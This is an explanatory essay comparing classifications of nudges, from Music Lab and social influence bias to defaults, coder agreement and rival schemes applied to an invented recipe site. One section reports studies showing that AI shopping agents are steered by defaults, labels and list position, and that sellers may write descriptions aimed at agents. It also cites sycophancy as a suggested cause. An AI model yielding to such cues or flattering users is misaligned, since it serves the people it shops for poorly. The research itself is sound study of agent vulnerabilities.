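Popularity information has a clearer effect when it distinguishes one item from another. In the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads,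 so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has nearly all of them:

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all ordered pairs of songs) / (2 × S × sum of all shares)

Here mᵢ is song i's share of downloads and S is the number of songs. If four songs have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, G is 0.25. If one song takes 70% and the others 10% each, G rises to 0.45. In both Music Lab experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the world without them.

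The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song with 8% of downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by six percentage points. Visible counts increased this average too. Songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

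The first experiment isolated the effect of the download counts by showing the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top, and inequality and unpredictability both rose further. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but the second design combined the social cue with a decision-structure nudge, list order. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't separate the extra attention the top song got for its popularity from the extra attention it got for its position.

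False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) describes a similar music market where researchers inverted the songs' true popularity for 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so over time, although the very best ones eventually recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall, so platforms that fake popularity may reduce their total downloads.

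The social norm that worked in Halimeh and colleagues' experiments also marked some items and not others. Participants saw four hotels or coffees, and only the two sustainable ones carried a sentence such as "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel". A language model wrote these sentences. The researchers checked its environmental claims against data about the items, but not whether many guests had chosen the hotel. A commercial site that copied the method would need booking records to support that claim.

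Placing the cue on a single item doesn't always work. Jesse and Jannach's message that 90% of people liked a fish recipe had no significant effect by itself, though their groups were small. Popularity probably matters more when people know little else about an item, as with an unknown band, than when they can see that a dish is fish and already know whether they like fish.

### How clicks on a popular item shape the next ranking

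A social cue changes behaviour, and a recommender uses behaviour as data. In this invented example, 10,000 people each week cook either lentil soup or tomato soup, and they like both equally:

1. In the first week, chance gives the lentil soup 5,040 cooks and the tomato soup 4,960.
2. The site puts "most cooked this week" on the lentil soup. The badge persuades one in ten of the 5,000 people who would have cooked tomato soup, so the second week's figures are 5,500 and 4,500.
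3. The algorithm treats these choices as evidence of taste and moves the lentil soup above the tomato soup. The higher position wins over another one in ten of the remaining tomato cooks, and the figures become 5,950 and 4,050.

A random gap of 80 people has grown to 1,900 without any change in taste. If the site removed the badge, the lentil soup would keep part of its lead because the algorithm has already learned from the badge's effect. A researcher who arrived in the fourth week would see only a list with lentil soup at the top and might attribute the whole lead to its position in the list.

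Social influence also distorts ratings. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users rate one another's comments. According to MIT News, the site was similar to Reddit, and the experiment randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Randomising was necessary because a high score might otherwise reflect either a good comment or the influence of earlier votes. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Users corrected artificial negative ratings, so on such a site undeserved praise does more lasting damage to the data than undeserved criticism.

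Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on which ratings happened to come first. In a recommender, a difference in average stars may therefore be due to chance in the early ratings.

*Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) extends the argument to science, where Google Scholar and Web of Science influence which papers researchers find. It describes success in Music Lab as "largely independent of quality", which is too strong, because songs that people preferred without seeing any counts also did better on average when counts were shown. The feedback loop distorts the ranking most among items of middling appeal, where small early differences can decide the order.

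An operator can measure the loop by hiding the badge and shuffling the order for a random tenth of users. In the soup example, about 500 of those 1,000 people would cook each soup, and the operator would learn that the lead was artificial. This copies the Music Lab group that saw no download counts. The users in this tenth get a less helpful list, but without them the operator would be training the algorithm on the effects of its own interface.

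### Star ratings and public pledges

A user who sees an average rating of 4.7 stars learns that other people liked the recipe and that it is probably good. If the social category covers any message about other people, a user rating belongs there, while a nutrition score that the site calculates from the ingredients is decision information. This rule classifies the rating clearly, but it doesn't identify which of the two messages influenced the user. An experimenter could test this by showing one group the 4.7 as an average of users' ratings and another group the same number as a test kitchen's score. However, the second version adds an expert messenger, so a purely informational star rating may be impossible to build.

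Even papers that share an author can classify social norms differently. Jannach co-wrote both the survey that moved these norms to the social category and the paper by Halimeh and colleagues. That paper follows Münscher and colleagues and puts its social norm under decision information. Anyone collecting studies of social cues therefore has to check what each experimenter showed people, rather than rely on the category named in the paper.

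A public pledge is difficult for a different reason. Jesse and Jannach place it under decision assistance, but explain its effect by the "external pressure" it creates. If the recipe user announces to her friends that she will cook low-fat dinners this month, she has made a promise and acquired an audience. A site can offer these separately:

| | Friends can't see what she cooks | Friends can see what she cooks |
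| --- | --- | --- |
| **No pledge** | Ordinary page | Changed social consequences (decision structure) |
| **Pledge** | Private commitment (decision assistance) | Public commitment (decision assistance) |

Comparing all four versions, as in the factorial design of the wireless study, would separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the audience. An experimenter who compared only the ordinary page with the public pledge could not tell whether the user followed through because she had promised to or because her friends were watching.

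## What goes wrong when design changes and psychological effects are mixed?

Many lists of nudges include both design changes, such as defaults, and psychological effects in the chooser's mind, such as loss aversion, as if a designer could pick either one. This is the main criticism of such lists, and it also applies to the four-category classification for recommender systems, although its creators made the same criticism.

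When a classification mixes design changes with psychological effects, two coders can file the same nudge under different categories and may both be right. On the invented recipe page, the box "add ingredients to basket" comes preselected. One coder might file it under "setting defaults", which is a design change, and another under "loss aversion", which is a psychological effect. Coders can see on the page that the box is preselected, but they can't see why a user leaves it ticked. She may not have bothered to untick it, or she may have taken it as advice from the site.

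### One default, several explanations

Münscher and colleagues found that earlier researchers had organised nudges in two ways. Some started from the mind, as Datta and Mullainathan (2012) did when they listed four mental constraints that a nudge might address: self-control, attention, cognitive capacity and understanding. Others started from the decision situation, as Johnson and colleagues (2012) did with entries such as setting defaults and reducing the number of alternatives. Either approach could work, but researchers often mixed them. According to Münscher and colleagues, Dolan and colleagues conceded that critics might object to this mixing in MINDSPACE, which includes both affect (a psychological effect) and defaults (a design change).

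Münscher and colleagues argue that no dictionary could match each design change to a single psychological effect, because one design change can work through several effects and several design changes can work through the same effect. If so, mixing the two causes confusion, because terms such as "default" and "inertia" cannot be treated as two names for the same nudge.

Defaults are their main example. They cite research for three different explanations:

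- **Inertia.** People stay with whatever happens if they do nothing.
- **Implied endorsement.** People take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Loss aversion.** People treat the preselected option as their starting point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Loss aversion can also explain why a reworded message works when nobody has set a default. Reminders raise the same difficulty. Datta and Mullainathan matched reminders to inattention, but Münscher and colleagues point out that a reminder might also strengthen self-control. A user who reads "You wanted to eat less fat" may have remembered her goal but needed help resisting the creamy pasta.

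The three explanations of defaults predict different things. The predictions below follow from the explanations and are not experimental results.

| If the preselected box works through... | the user leaves it ticked because... | and the effect should shrink when... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inertia | doing nothing is easiest | the site makes everybody tap "yes" or "no" |
| Implied endorsement | she thinks the site recommends it | she learns that the site ticks boxes at random |
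| Loss aversion | the ingredients already feel like hers | the page presents the basket as a rough draft |

All three explanations could be true at once, for different users or even for the same one. An experiment that only compares a ticked box with an unticked one can't separate them. To do that, researchers would have to keep the box ticked and vary something else, such as what they tell people about who ticked it.

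Vetter and his co-authors later collected some indirect evidence in three experiments on green defaults, such as a preselected green electricity tariff. They also measured people's environmental attitudes. Defaults and attitudes both influenced choices, and neither limited the other's influence. If defaults only worked on people who didn't care, they should have made little difference to people with strong views. The results count against the simplest version of the inertia explanation, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right.

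Münscher and colleagues want designers to consider psychology before choosing a technique. A designer would first define the behaviour she wants to change and check that a nudge is suitable. She would then look for the "behavioral bottleneck", which is the psychological reason why people don't already behave that way. For example, people may not understand what an insurance policy costs, or may fail to act on a wish to stop smoking. Finally, she would go through the nine techniques and decide which to test. Münscher and colleagues admit that no simple rule leads from a bottleneck to a technique. This is consistent with their argument, but it means that a designer can't decide what to build from the classification alone.

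### Effects that became mechanisms

Jesse and Jannach also object to lists that put defaults next to anchoring and framing, citing Meske and Potthoff's as an example. They use the term "nudging mechanism" only for practical ways to nudge, and list 58 psychological effects from the literature separately. They looked for explicit statements about which effect explains which mechanism, and report finding them for only 22 of the 87 mechanisms. They suspect that researchers often defined the others from experience instead of theory.

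Even the figure of 22 overstates how much the literature explains. Jesse and Jannach's table of these statements has 23 rows, and ten of them pair a mechanism with an effect of essentially the same name, such as "loss aversion", "framing" or the "spotlight effect". Four more are nearly as circular, such as the one that pairs making resources scarce with a "scarcity effect". The effect adds something to the explanation in the remaining nine rows, or about a tenth of the 87 mechanisms.

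Some of those nine are doubtful. The table lists "herd instinct bias" as the explanation for a recommendation from an opinion leader, but herd instinct means following a group, and an opinion leader is one person. It lists the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have seen before, as the explanation for priming, but priming is itself on the list of 58 effects. The more convincing rows support the many-to-many argument. For example, the table links setting defaults to status quo bias, loss aversion and decision inertia, though not to implied endorsement.

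Seventeen names appear on both the list of mechanisms and the list of effects, with small variations. Fourteen of them are among the 19 entries under "phrasing of information", the subcategory for mechanisms tied to a single psychological phenomenon.

Some of the 19 entries have the name of an effect but describe something a designer can do. The entry for anchoring, for example, suggests showing the price before a reduction. A better name would fix these. About ten entries describe only how people think:

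- "Loss aversion" says that losing €100 is worse than winning €100.
- "Mental accounting" says that people group payments into fictitious accounts, such as one for presents and one for holidays.
- "Spotlight effect" says that users overestimate the significance of their own actions.

A designer can't add any of these to a page. Two of them can be rewritten as design changes:

| Entry | Rewritten as a design change | Example on the recipe site | New subcategory |
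| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss aversion | Describe an outcome as a loss instead of the equivalent gain | "Cook the pasta and you lose €3" instead of "Cook the soup and you save €3" | Translate information |
| Mental accounting | Show spending under separate named budgets | "You have €12 left for vegetables this week" | Make information visible |

A coder could recognise both of these on a screen. The first is a kind of framing, which the catalogue already contains, so the total falls by one. But "loss aversion" could also be rewritten as "preselect an option", which belongs to decision structure, or as "pay a bonus in advance and take it back if the person fails". Anyone who finds an old experiment under "loss aversion" therefore has to check the original paper to see what the experimenters changed.

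Two of the names even seem to be swapped. Jesse and Jannach list "hyperbolic discounting", people's tendency to give too much weight to what is immediate, as a mechanism and define it as decoupling a purchase from its payment. They list "decoupling" as a psychological effect.

Jesse and Jannach took most of these names from earlier work. One conference paper, by Schär and Stanoevska-Slabeva (2019), is among the sources for 13 of the 19 entries. Jesse and Jannach had to report such names in a survey of what researchers call nudges, but when classifying design changes they could have left them out or moved them to the list of effects.

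### Why the psychological effect still matters

Sorting nudges only by design has a serious drawback because the design alone does not show whether a nudge will work elsewhere. Dewies and Reisch (2025), in *META BI*, argue that psychological effects are essential for understanding why an intervention works, citing Grüne-Yanoff (2016) in support. They add that the same nudge can trigger different effects depending on who launches it.

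Suppose a health charity's recipe site preselects lentil soup and many more people cook it. A supermarket then copies the design. If the default worked through inertia, it should work for the supermarket too. If it worked because people trusted the charity's advice, it may fail, since shoppers may suspect the supermarket of trying to clear its stock of lentils. Both designs are defaults, so researchers can't tell from that label that their effects might differ.

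This is a good reason to record the psychological effect, but not to put effects and designs in one list. A researcher can record them in separate columns and note whether anyone tested the effect or only assumed it, so that readers don't mistake an assumption for a finding.

META BI is an attempt at a fuller record. It describes a nudge along 20 dimensions, which cover the intervention, the organisation behind it, the people it targets, the behaviour and the environment. One dimension is the psychological effect, which Dewies and Reisch call the "mechanism". To find out which effects to include, they went through 188 descriptions of interventions from earlier lists, among them those of Münscher and colleagues and of Jesse and Jannach. They added a new effect whenever the existing ones could not account for an intervention. The final version has 17:

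| Group | Psychological effects |
| --- | --- |
| Social influence | Endorsement, social standards, reciprocity, status seeking |
| Expectations | Material expectation, immaterial expectation, emotions |
| Effort and ease | Physical effort, cognitive effort, ease of use |
| Choice processing | Thinking mode, frames, cognitive operation |
| Goals and self-regulation | Goals and commitment, performance comparison, normative comparison, remembering |

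Over several rounds, 44 experts commented on drafts. A frequent complaint in the first main round was that the effects overlapped. Dewies and Reisch responded by stating that the effects are not mutually exclusive and that a nudge can have any number of them. That is sensible if the relation between nudges and effects is many-to-many, but it gives up the usual requirement that the categories in a classification be mutually exclusive.

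Dewies and Reisch's worked example is a green electricity default, a preselected checkbox shown to customers choosing a tariff. They code it as working through endorsement, social norms, and physical effort and ease. These effects and the three in Jesse and Jannach's table are all plausible, but the two sets overlap only in the idea that people avoid effort. Dewies and Reisch acknowledge that such coding is interpretative and that a nudge may not work through the effects coders assign to it.

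META BI also has a dimension for format, meaning what the nudge looks like, but Dewies and Reisch provide no labels for it because so many approaches exist. Researchers who use META BI therefore still need a classification of designs. They could use Münscher and colleagues' nine techniques or a cleaned-up version of Jesse and Jannach's subcategories.

### Do coders agree more on designs than on effects?

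Dewies and Reisch tested whether two trained coders would assign the same effects to 65 interventions. They took 55 of these from the coding test by Münscher and colleagues and added ten so that every effect occurred at least three times. The overlap allows a rough comparison between coding designs and coding effects.

| | Münscher and colleagues | Dewies and Reisch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What coders assigned | Design techniques | Psychological effects |
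| Labels to choose from | 9 | 17 |
| Labels per intervention | One | Any number, in order of importance |
| Coders | 4 | 2 |
| Interventions | 55 | 65 |
| Kappa | .60 (mean of all pairs) | .49 (fuzzy kappa), .47 (main effect only) |
| Complete agreement | 47% | 34% |

Fuzzy kappa is a version of kappa for cases that can have several labels. It gives coders partial credit when their labels overlap.

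Coders agreed less on effects than on design changes by every measure, but the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. In the META BI test, complete agreement required both coders to give an intervention identical labels, which is hard when there are several. If two coders had a 70% chance of agreeing on each of three labels, independently of the others, all three would match in only 34% of cases (0.7³). But Münscher and colleagues needed four people to agree, while Dewies and Reisch needed only two. The fairest comparison is between the kappas of .60 and .47, because both measure agreement between pairs of coders on one label per intervention. Even these tests differ in the number of labels available and in the ten added cases.

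The descriptions the coders read may also explain part of the gap. They were short and mostly described the format, as in "Offering people to commit themselves to a goal online". Coders can almost copy the design from that sentence, but to name the effect they must imagine how people would react. Dewies and Reisch give this as one reason for the modest agreement, and say another is that the effects can't be observed. They expect coders to do better with full studies, which contain more information. That seems likely if the experimenters tested for the effect, but otherwise coders would still have to guess it, though with more information.

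Keeping designs and effects apart is difficult even for researchers who have argued for it. Münscher's 2024 revision, described earlier, includes a type of nudge that creates "internal states". He may have had a good reason, because some designs share little except the state they are meant to produce. Background music and a countdown clock, for example, might both make a shopper hurry. But the clock also tells the shopper about a deadline, so a coder would have to decide whether it works as information or as pressure.

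### Nudging software that shops

Since 2025, several research groups have tested nudges on AI agents, programs that use a language model to browse, compare and buy things for someone. An agent doesn't get tired of clicking and has no possessions to lose, so if a default still changes its choices, the design change works without the human bias that usually explains it.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) reran a shopping experiment that other researchers had designed for people. In a simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents built on six language models chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. One version of the shop preselected one product in each pair, and another labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. For half of the agents, the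 researchers nudged the other product in each pair, so that any general preference for a product cancelled out.

The same team then tested three decision models, which pick from a set of options without generating text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) describes 600 shopping trips with each model. The figures below are the shares of choices that went to the target product.

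| Type of agent | No nudge | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language model, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues conclude that nudges can work without the cognitive limits that researchers usually use to explain their effect on people. They suggest that the effects on agents may come from training data, learned shortcuts and the way developers align models with human preferences. They call the default an "automatic" nudge and the label a "reflective" one, following a theory that divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Reasoning made the agents resist the automatic nudge and respond more to the reflective one.

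A simpler explanation also fits. The researchers told the agents to select their "preferred product" but gave them no preferences, so a claim that one carton of milk has the highest customer satisfaction is a good reason to buy it, while a preselected box is a much weaker one. An agent that weighed the evidence carefully would follow the label more and the default less, which is what happened when the researchers turned reasoning on. But the effect was very uneven. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default by then had essentially no effect on it.

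An even simpler explanation for the decision models' strong response to defaults may be that preselecting a product changed which click came next, without anything like reluctance or habit. At each step, the software gave the model the page text, its past actions and the elements it could click, then clicked the element the model rated most probable. On a page with a preselected product, the agent could go straight to the next category, while on the other pages it had to click a product first. Researchers could test this explanation by making the agent confirm a product on every page. Kaltenpoth and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of fast, automatic processing, but they caution that the task and the software differed slightly from those in the language-model study.

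### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight language models, all now old, with people who had played the same game. Each player picked one of several baskets containing prizes worth different numbers of points. The contents were hidden in a table, and players lost points for each cell they looked at. In half of the rounds with a default, the game offered the player one basket at the start.

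People chose the default basket 51% of the time when nobody pointed it out and 88% of the time when the game offered it. When offered it, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it essentially every time. The models remained sensitive to nudges even when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

Taking the default was usually a good decision, though. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, and accepting it at once avoided the penalty for looking. The three models that always took it earned an estimated 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for perfect play. "Hypersensitive" fairly describes how much the offer changed the models' choices, but it doesn't mean they chose badly in this game.

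The pattern also varied by nudge. When the game suggested another basket after the player had already chosen, people switched with a probability of .34. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched with a probability of only .13 and o3-mini .15. The claim that agents are easier to nudge than people would therefore be wrong for these two models and this nudge. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a later paper on consumer choices, nevertheless concludes broadly that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues".

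Cherep and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what a user seems to want, which models can acquire from training on human feedback. If they are right, defaults influence these models through something closer to implied endorsement than to inertia.

### List position without a reader's eye

List order is a clearer example of a design change that still affects choices when its usual explanation doesn't apply. People often choose what is at the top of a list because they look there first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, so the agents received the whole page at once. The researchers shuffled the products at random and also varied prices, ratings and tags. All three models they analysed still chose products from the top row more often.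 The models also favoured products tagged "Overall Pick" and avoided those tagged "Sponsored".

The researchers estimated a score U for each product from its position and other features. The model's probability of choosing product j is then:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (sum of exp(U) over all eight products)

If the products are identical, only the position terms matter. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to the score and the first column adds 1.122, so the top-left product scores 2.167. The exponential of that score is 8.7, and the exponentials for all eight positions add up to 23.4, so the top-left product has a 37% chance of being chosen, compared with 12.5% if the choice were random. The same calculation gives about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the two middle columns, and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured the columns on the right.

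Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so these preferences did not come from looking at a page. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effects. This fits easily into a classification by design, because list order is the same nudging mechanism whether a person or a program is choosing. If list order had been filed under "limited attention", it would need a different category.

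The same experiment also supports the case for studying the underlying process. Nobody could have predicted from the label "order effects" that GPT-4.1 would favour the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the advantage even though the page had not changed.

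### Defining a nudge by its outcome

A third approach defines nudges by their effect on choices, without specifying a particular design or psychological mechanism. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a "mecha-nudge" as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. The definition doesn't refer to any bias, and the change need not be intentional. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. A shopper already reading the reviews may ignore the phrase, while an AI shopping agent may act on it.

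To measure such changes, Frey and Ethayarajh ask how much a product description helps a given model predict an agent's decision. They call this usable information and measure it in bits:

usable information = uncertainty without the description − uncertainty with it

For a single decision, the uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to what the agent decided. Suppose the model gives that decision a probability of 50% without the description and 75% with it. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.415 bits, so the description contains 0.585 bits of usable information about the decision.

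Frey and Ethayarajh applied this to more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more information that a language model could use, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in the information they could use. The data are observational, so they can't show whether sellers were deliberately writing for AI agents or copying successful competitors. More usable information also doesn't mean that agents select a product more often, since a clearer description can make rejection more predictable.

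This definition works for choosers whose inner workings nobody understands, and it measures very different design changes on one scale. It is much less practical for sorting nudges, because a coder can find a preselected box by looking at the page, but to identify a mecha-nudge she would have to run a model on the old and new descriptions and test both on people. The result could also change with the next version of the model.

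## How do rival classifications sort the same nudge?

The four-category scheme has many rivals, most of which classify nudges by a different criterion. Some researchers, such as Münscher and colleagues, sort nudges by what the designer changes. Others sort them by the influence they rely on, by whether the user can tell what they are doing, or by what engineers have built so far. The "most cooked this week" badge can therefore have a different label in every scheme without any label being wrong. But some schemes that use the same criterion still label the same nudge differently, and a researcher who wants to combine studies has to resolve those disagreements.

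### Setting up the task and describing the options

*Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) divides a choice architect's tools into those for structuring the choice task and those for describing the options, which correspond roughly to what people see and how they see it. The first group includes the number of options, decision aids, defaults, time limits and splitting a long decision into stages. The second includes grouping the options, labelling numbers as good or bad, and converting figures such as fuel economy into a form that people can compare. Jesse and Jannach note that a 2019 review by Hummel and Maedche also has only two top-level groups, with almost the same names.

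Two groups are easy to remember, but some nudges fit neither. A line reminding the user of her goal doesn't structure the task or describe a recipe. A popularity badge describes a recipe only if other people's choices count as one of its attributes. Münscher and colleagues thought that such broad categories could help describe a decision but that they gave little guidance to anyone designing an intervention. They also objected that Johnson and colleagues pair each tool with one problem, such as defaults with inertia, as if the tool had no other use.

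Johnson and colleagues list recommender systems as a single tool, a decision aid that helps people find suitable products with less searching. Jesse and Jannach treat them as a setting for fourteen different mechanisms. Johnson and colleagues partly anticipate this view, because they cite research in which recommenders steered people through the products shown next to the recommended one and through the attributes the system emphasised. Since the first method changes what people see and the second changes how they see it, recommenders belong in both of Johnson and colleagues' groups, although they are listed only in the first group.

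### Nine influences

MINDSPACE, the 2010 list by Dolan and colleagues, is organized by what influences people. Its nine headings are messenger (who delivers the information), incentives, norms (what other people do), defaults, salience (what stands out), priming (cues that people barely notice), affect (emotional associations), commitments, and ego (the wish to feel good about oneself).

This classification works well as a checklist for generating ideas. A designer at the recipe site could go down the list, notice that the page has no messenger, and add a cook whom users trust. The classification is harder to use for coding finished designs, because several headings often apply to the same nudge. The line about the user's goal could go under salience, because it draws her attention to the goal, or under commitments, because she set the goal herself. Salience would also cover both the top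 slot and the "low fat" label, although the site made one by reordering recipes and the other by adding text.

### Can the user see the nudge?

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, sort nudges by two questions about the person being nudged. The first is how she thinks, automatically or reflectively, a division that Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues later applied to AI agents. In their view, every nudge affects automatic thinking, but some do so to influence a deliberate choice, while others change behaviour without any deliberation.

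The second question is whether the nudge is transparent. They call it transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. The two questions give four cells:

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Involves reflective thinking** | "Look right" painted on London streets; calorie counts on menus | Wording the risks of a medical treatment to favour one choice |
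| **Automatic thinking only** | Setting office printers to double-sided; relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Rearranging a cafeteria so that people head for the salad first; making everyone an organ donor unless they opt out |

Defaults appear in both cells of the bottom row, transparent and non-transparent. Double-sided printing is transparent because people see the result immediately, whereas few people have ever thought about the default for organ donation. Visual tricks on roads also appear in both cells. Hansen and Jespersen classify stripes that make drivers feel they are speeding up as non-transparent, but fake speed bumps painted on a Philadelphia street as transparent, because drivers understand the trick once they drive over it. The average speed there fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month, but regular drivers may learn to ignore the paint.

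A coder therefore can't fill in these cells from a screenshot alone, because she has to know who will see the design, how often, and what happens afterwards. Hansen and Jespersen acknowledge that some nudges are borderline or move between cells over time. They also admit they have little evidence for the thinking axis. For example, they explain how a picture of a fly in a urinal makes men stop and aim, but add that nobody has yet tested this explanation with a brain scanner.

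Transparency to the user is also different from transparency to the public. *Transparency and nudging* (2024), a review of the empirical research, distinguishes two criticisms of opaque nudges. The ethical criticism is that they may threaten the chooser's autonomy, and the political one is that citizens expect to be able to scrutinise what their government does. A recipe site that explained its ranking on a help page would partly answer the political criticism. The ranking would still be non-transparent in Hansen and Jespersen's sense, because the user could not tell from the list alone how the recipes were ranked.

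### What had researchers built?

Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues (2019), in *23 Ways to Nudge*, started from working prototypes. They searched leading journals and conferences in human-computer interaction from 2008 to 2017, kept 71 papers, and found 23 mechanisms, which they sorted into six groups:

| Group | Mechanisms | One of the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitate | Defaults, opt-out policies, positioning, hiding, suggesting alternatives | A snack website that put unhealthy snacks on its last two pages |
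| Confront | Time buffers, reminders of consequences, friction, multiple viewpoints | A browser plugin that held back Facebook posts for ten seconds |
| Deceive | Inferior alternatives, altered memories of an experience, placebos, deceptive visualisations | A game that announced extra time but gave no reward for using it |
| Social influence | Reciprocity, public commitment, visibility of one's actions, social comparison | A watch face that showed another walker's progress next to the user's own |
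| Fear | Scarcity, reducing psychological distance | A simulated flood to encourage people to buy insurance |
| Reinforce | Just-in-time prompts, ambient feedback, empathy, subliminal priming | A device that buzzed after a long period of sitting still |

The six groups are not based on a single principle. "Fear" is an emotion, "social influence" is a source of pressure, and "deceive" is partly a judgement about the designer's honesty. A countdown showing what an average user has already bought would fit both "fear" and "social influence", and it would also fit "deceive" if the numbers were false.

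Caraban and colleagues report that two researchers agreed well on which papers to include (a kappa of .77). They give no such figure for sorting nudges into groups, so the reported agreement doesn't show whether other people would sort them the same way.

Jesse and Jannach found it somewhat surprising that the review by Caraban and colleagues did not treat recommender systems as a way of nudging. The selection rules probably explain part of this omission. Caraban and colleagues excluded techniques used by commercial systems and required each paper to describe the cognitive bias that its nudge relied on, which a paper about a better ranking algorithm would seldom do. They did include relevant experiments, such as the wireless network app and the comparison of search results in a list and a grid, but classified them as examples of positioning.

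### The recipe page under five schemes

None of these researchers classified the invented recipe page, so the placements below are based on their definitions and closest examples. The last row covers the 3,990 recipes that the user doesn't see.

| Element | Jesse and Jannach | Johnson and colleagues | MINDSPACE | Hansen and Jespersen | Caraban and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
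| Soup in the top slot | Decision structure | Structuring the task | Salience | Automatic, not transparent | Facilitate (positioning) |
| "Low fat" label | Decision information | Describing the options | Salience | Reflective, transparent | No clear place |
| Preselected box | Decision structure | Structuring the task | Defaults | Automatic, transparent if she notices it | Facilitate (defaults) |
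| "Most cooked this week" badge | Social decision appeal | Describing the options, at a stretch | Norms | Reflective, transparent | Social influence |
| Line about her goal | Decision assistance | No clear place | Commitments or salience | Reflective, transparent | Reinforce (just-in-time prompts) |
| Recipes left out | Decision information (hiding) | Structuring the task | No clear place | Not transparent, thinking unclear | Facilitate (hiding) |

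Jesse and Jannach's classification is the only one of the five with a reasonably clear place for every element. This is to be expected, since they compiled their list partly from the others, and it helps anyone who has to code a whole page.

Jesse and Jannach's entry for the missing recipes is the weakest in their column. Their survey lists hiding as a way to increase salience, which puts it under decision information, a category for nudges that leave the options unchanged. The problem seems to come from a small change in wording. Caraban and colleagues, whom they cite for the mechanism, define hiding as making undesirable options harder to *reach*, while Jesse and Jannach define it as making undesirable options or information harder to *see*. Their definition fits covering up a recipe's calorie count well, but leaving 3,990 recipes off a page fits Caraban and colleagues' definition and belongs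 under decision structure.

Some researchers would drop that row. According to Jesse and Jannach's survey, Karlsen and Andersen (2019) consider removing options more typical of persuasion than of nudging.

Hansen and Jespersen's column groups the label, the badge and the goal line together because users can read all three and think about them. It separates these from the top slot and the missing recipes, which they can hardly detect. The four-category scheme has no equivalent division. A regulator deciding what a site must disclose would probably find this division more useful than the one between information and structure.

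### Disputes over the same designs

Classification schemes can really contradict each other only if they are meant to answer the same question. Münscher and colleagues, Jesse and Jannach, and Johnson and colleagues all set out to classify what the designer does, yet they disagree about several common designs. The last column shows Caraban and colleagues' groups for comparison.

| Nudge | Münscher and colleagues | Jesse and Jannach | Johnson and colleagues | Caraban and colleagues |
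| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhealthy dish in the middle of a menu | Decision assistance | Decision structure | Structuring the task | Facilitate |
| Decoy | Decision structure | Decision information | Structuring the task | Deceive |
| Options grouped into categories | Decision structure | Decision structure | Describing the options | No separate mechanism |
| Offer with a time limit | No separate technique | Decision information | Structuring the task | Fear |
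| Public pledge | Decision assistance | Decision assistance | No tool listed | Social influence |

The schemes classify position differently because they are based on different explanations of why it works. Münscher and colleagues attribute its effect to attention, while Caraban and colleagues attribute it to people's tendency to take the path of least resistance.

One of Caraban and colleagues' own examples suggests a third reason position matters, which is comparison. Cai and Xu (2008) sorted the products in an online shop by quality. When the best products came first, shoppers used the first one as a reference for the rest and cared more about quality. When the worst came first, they cared more about price. This has little to do with noticing a product or with the effort of reaching it. If position can work through attention, effort or comparison, it is safer to classify it by the designer's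 action, changing the order. Jesse and Jannach's placement under decision structure is therefore the best of the four.

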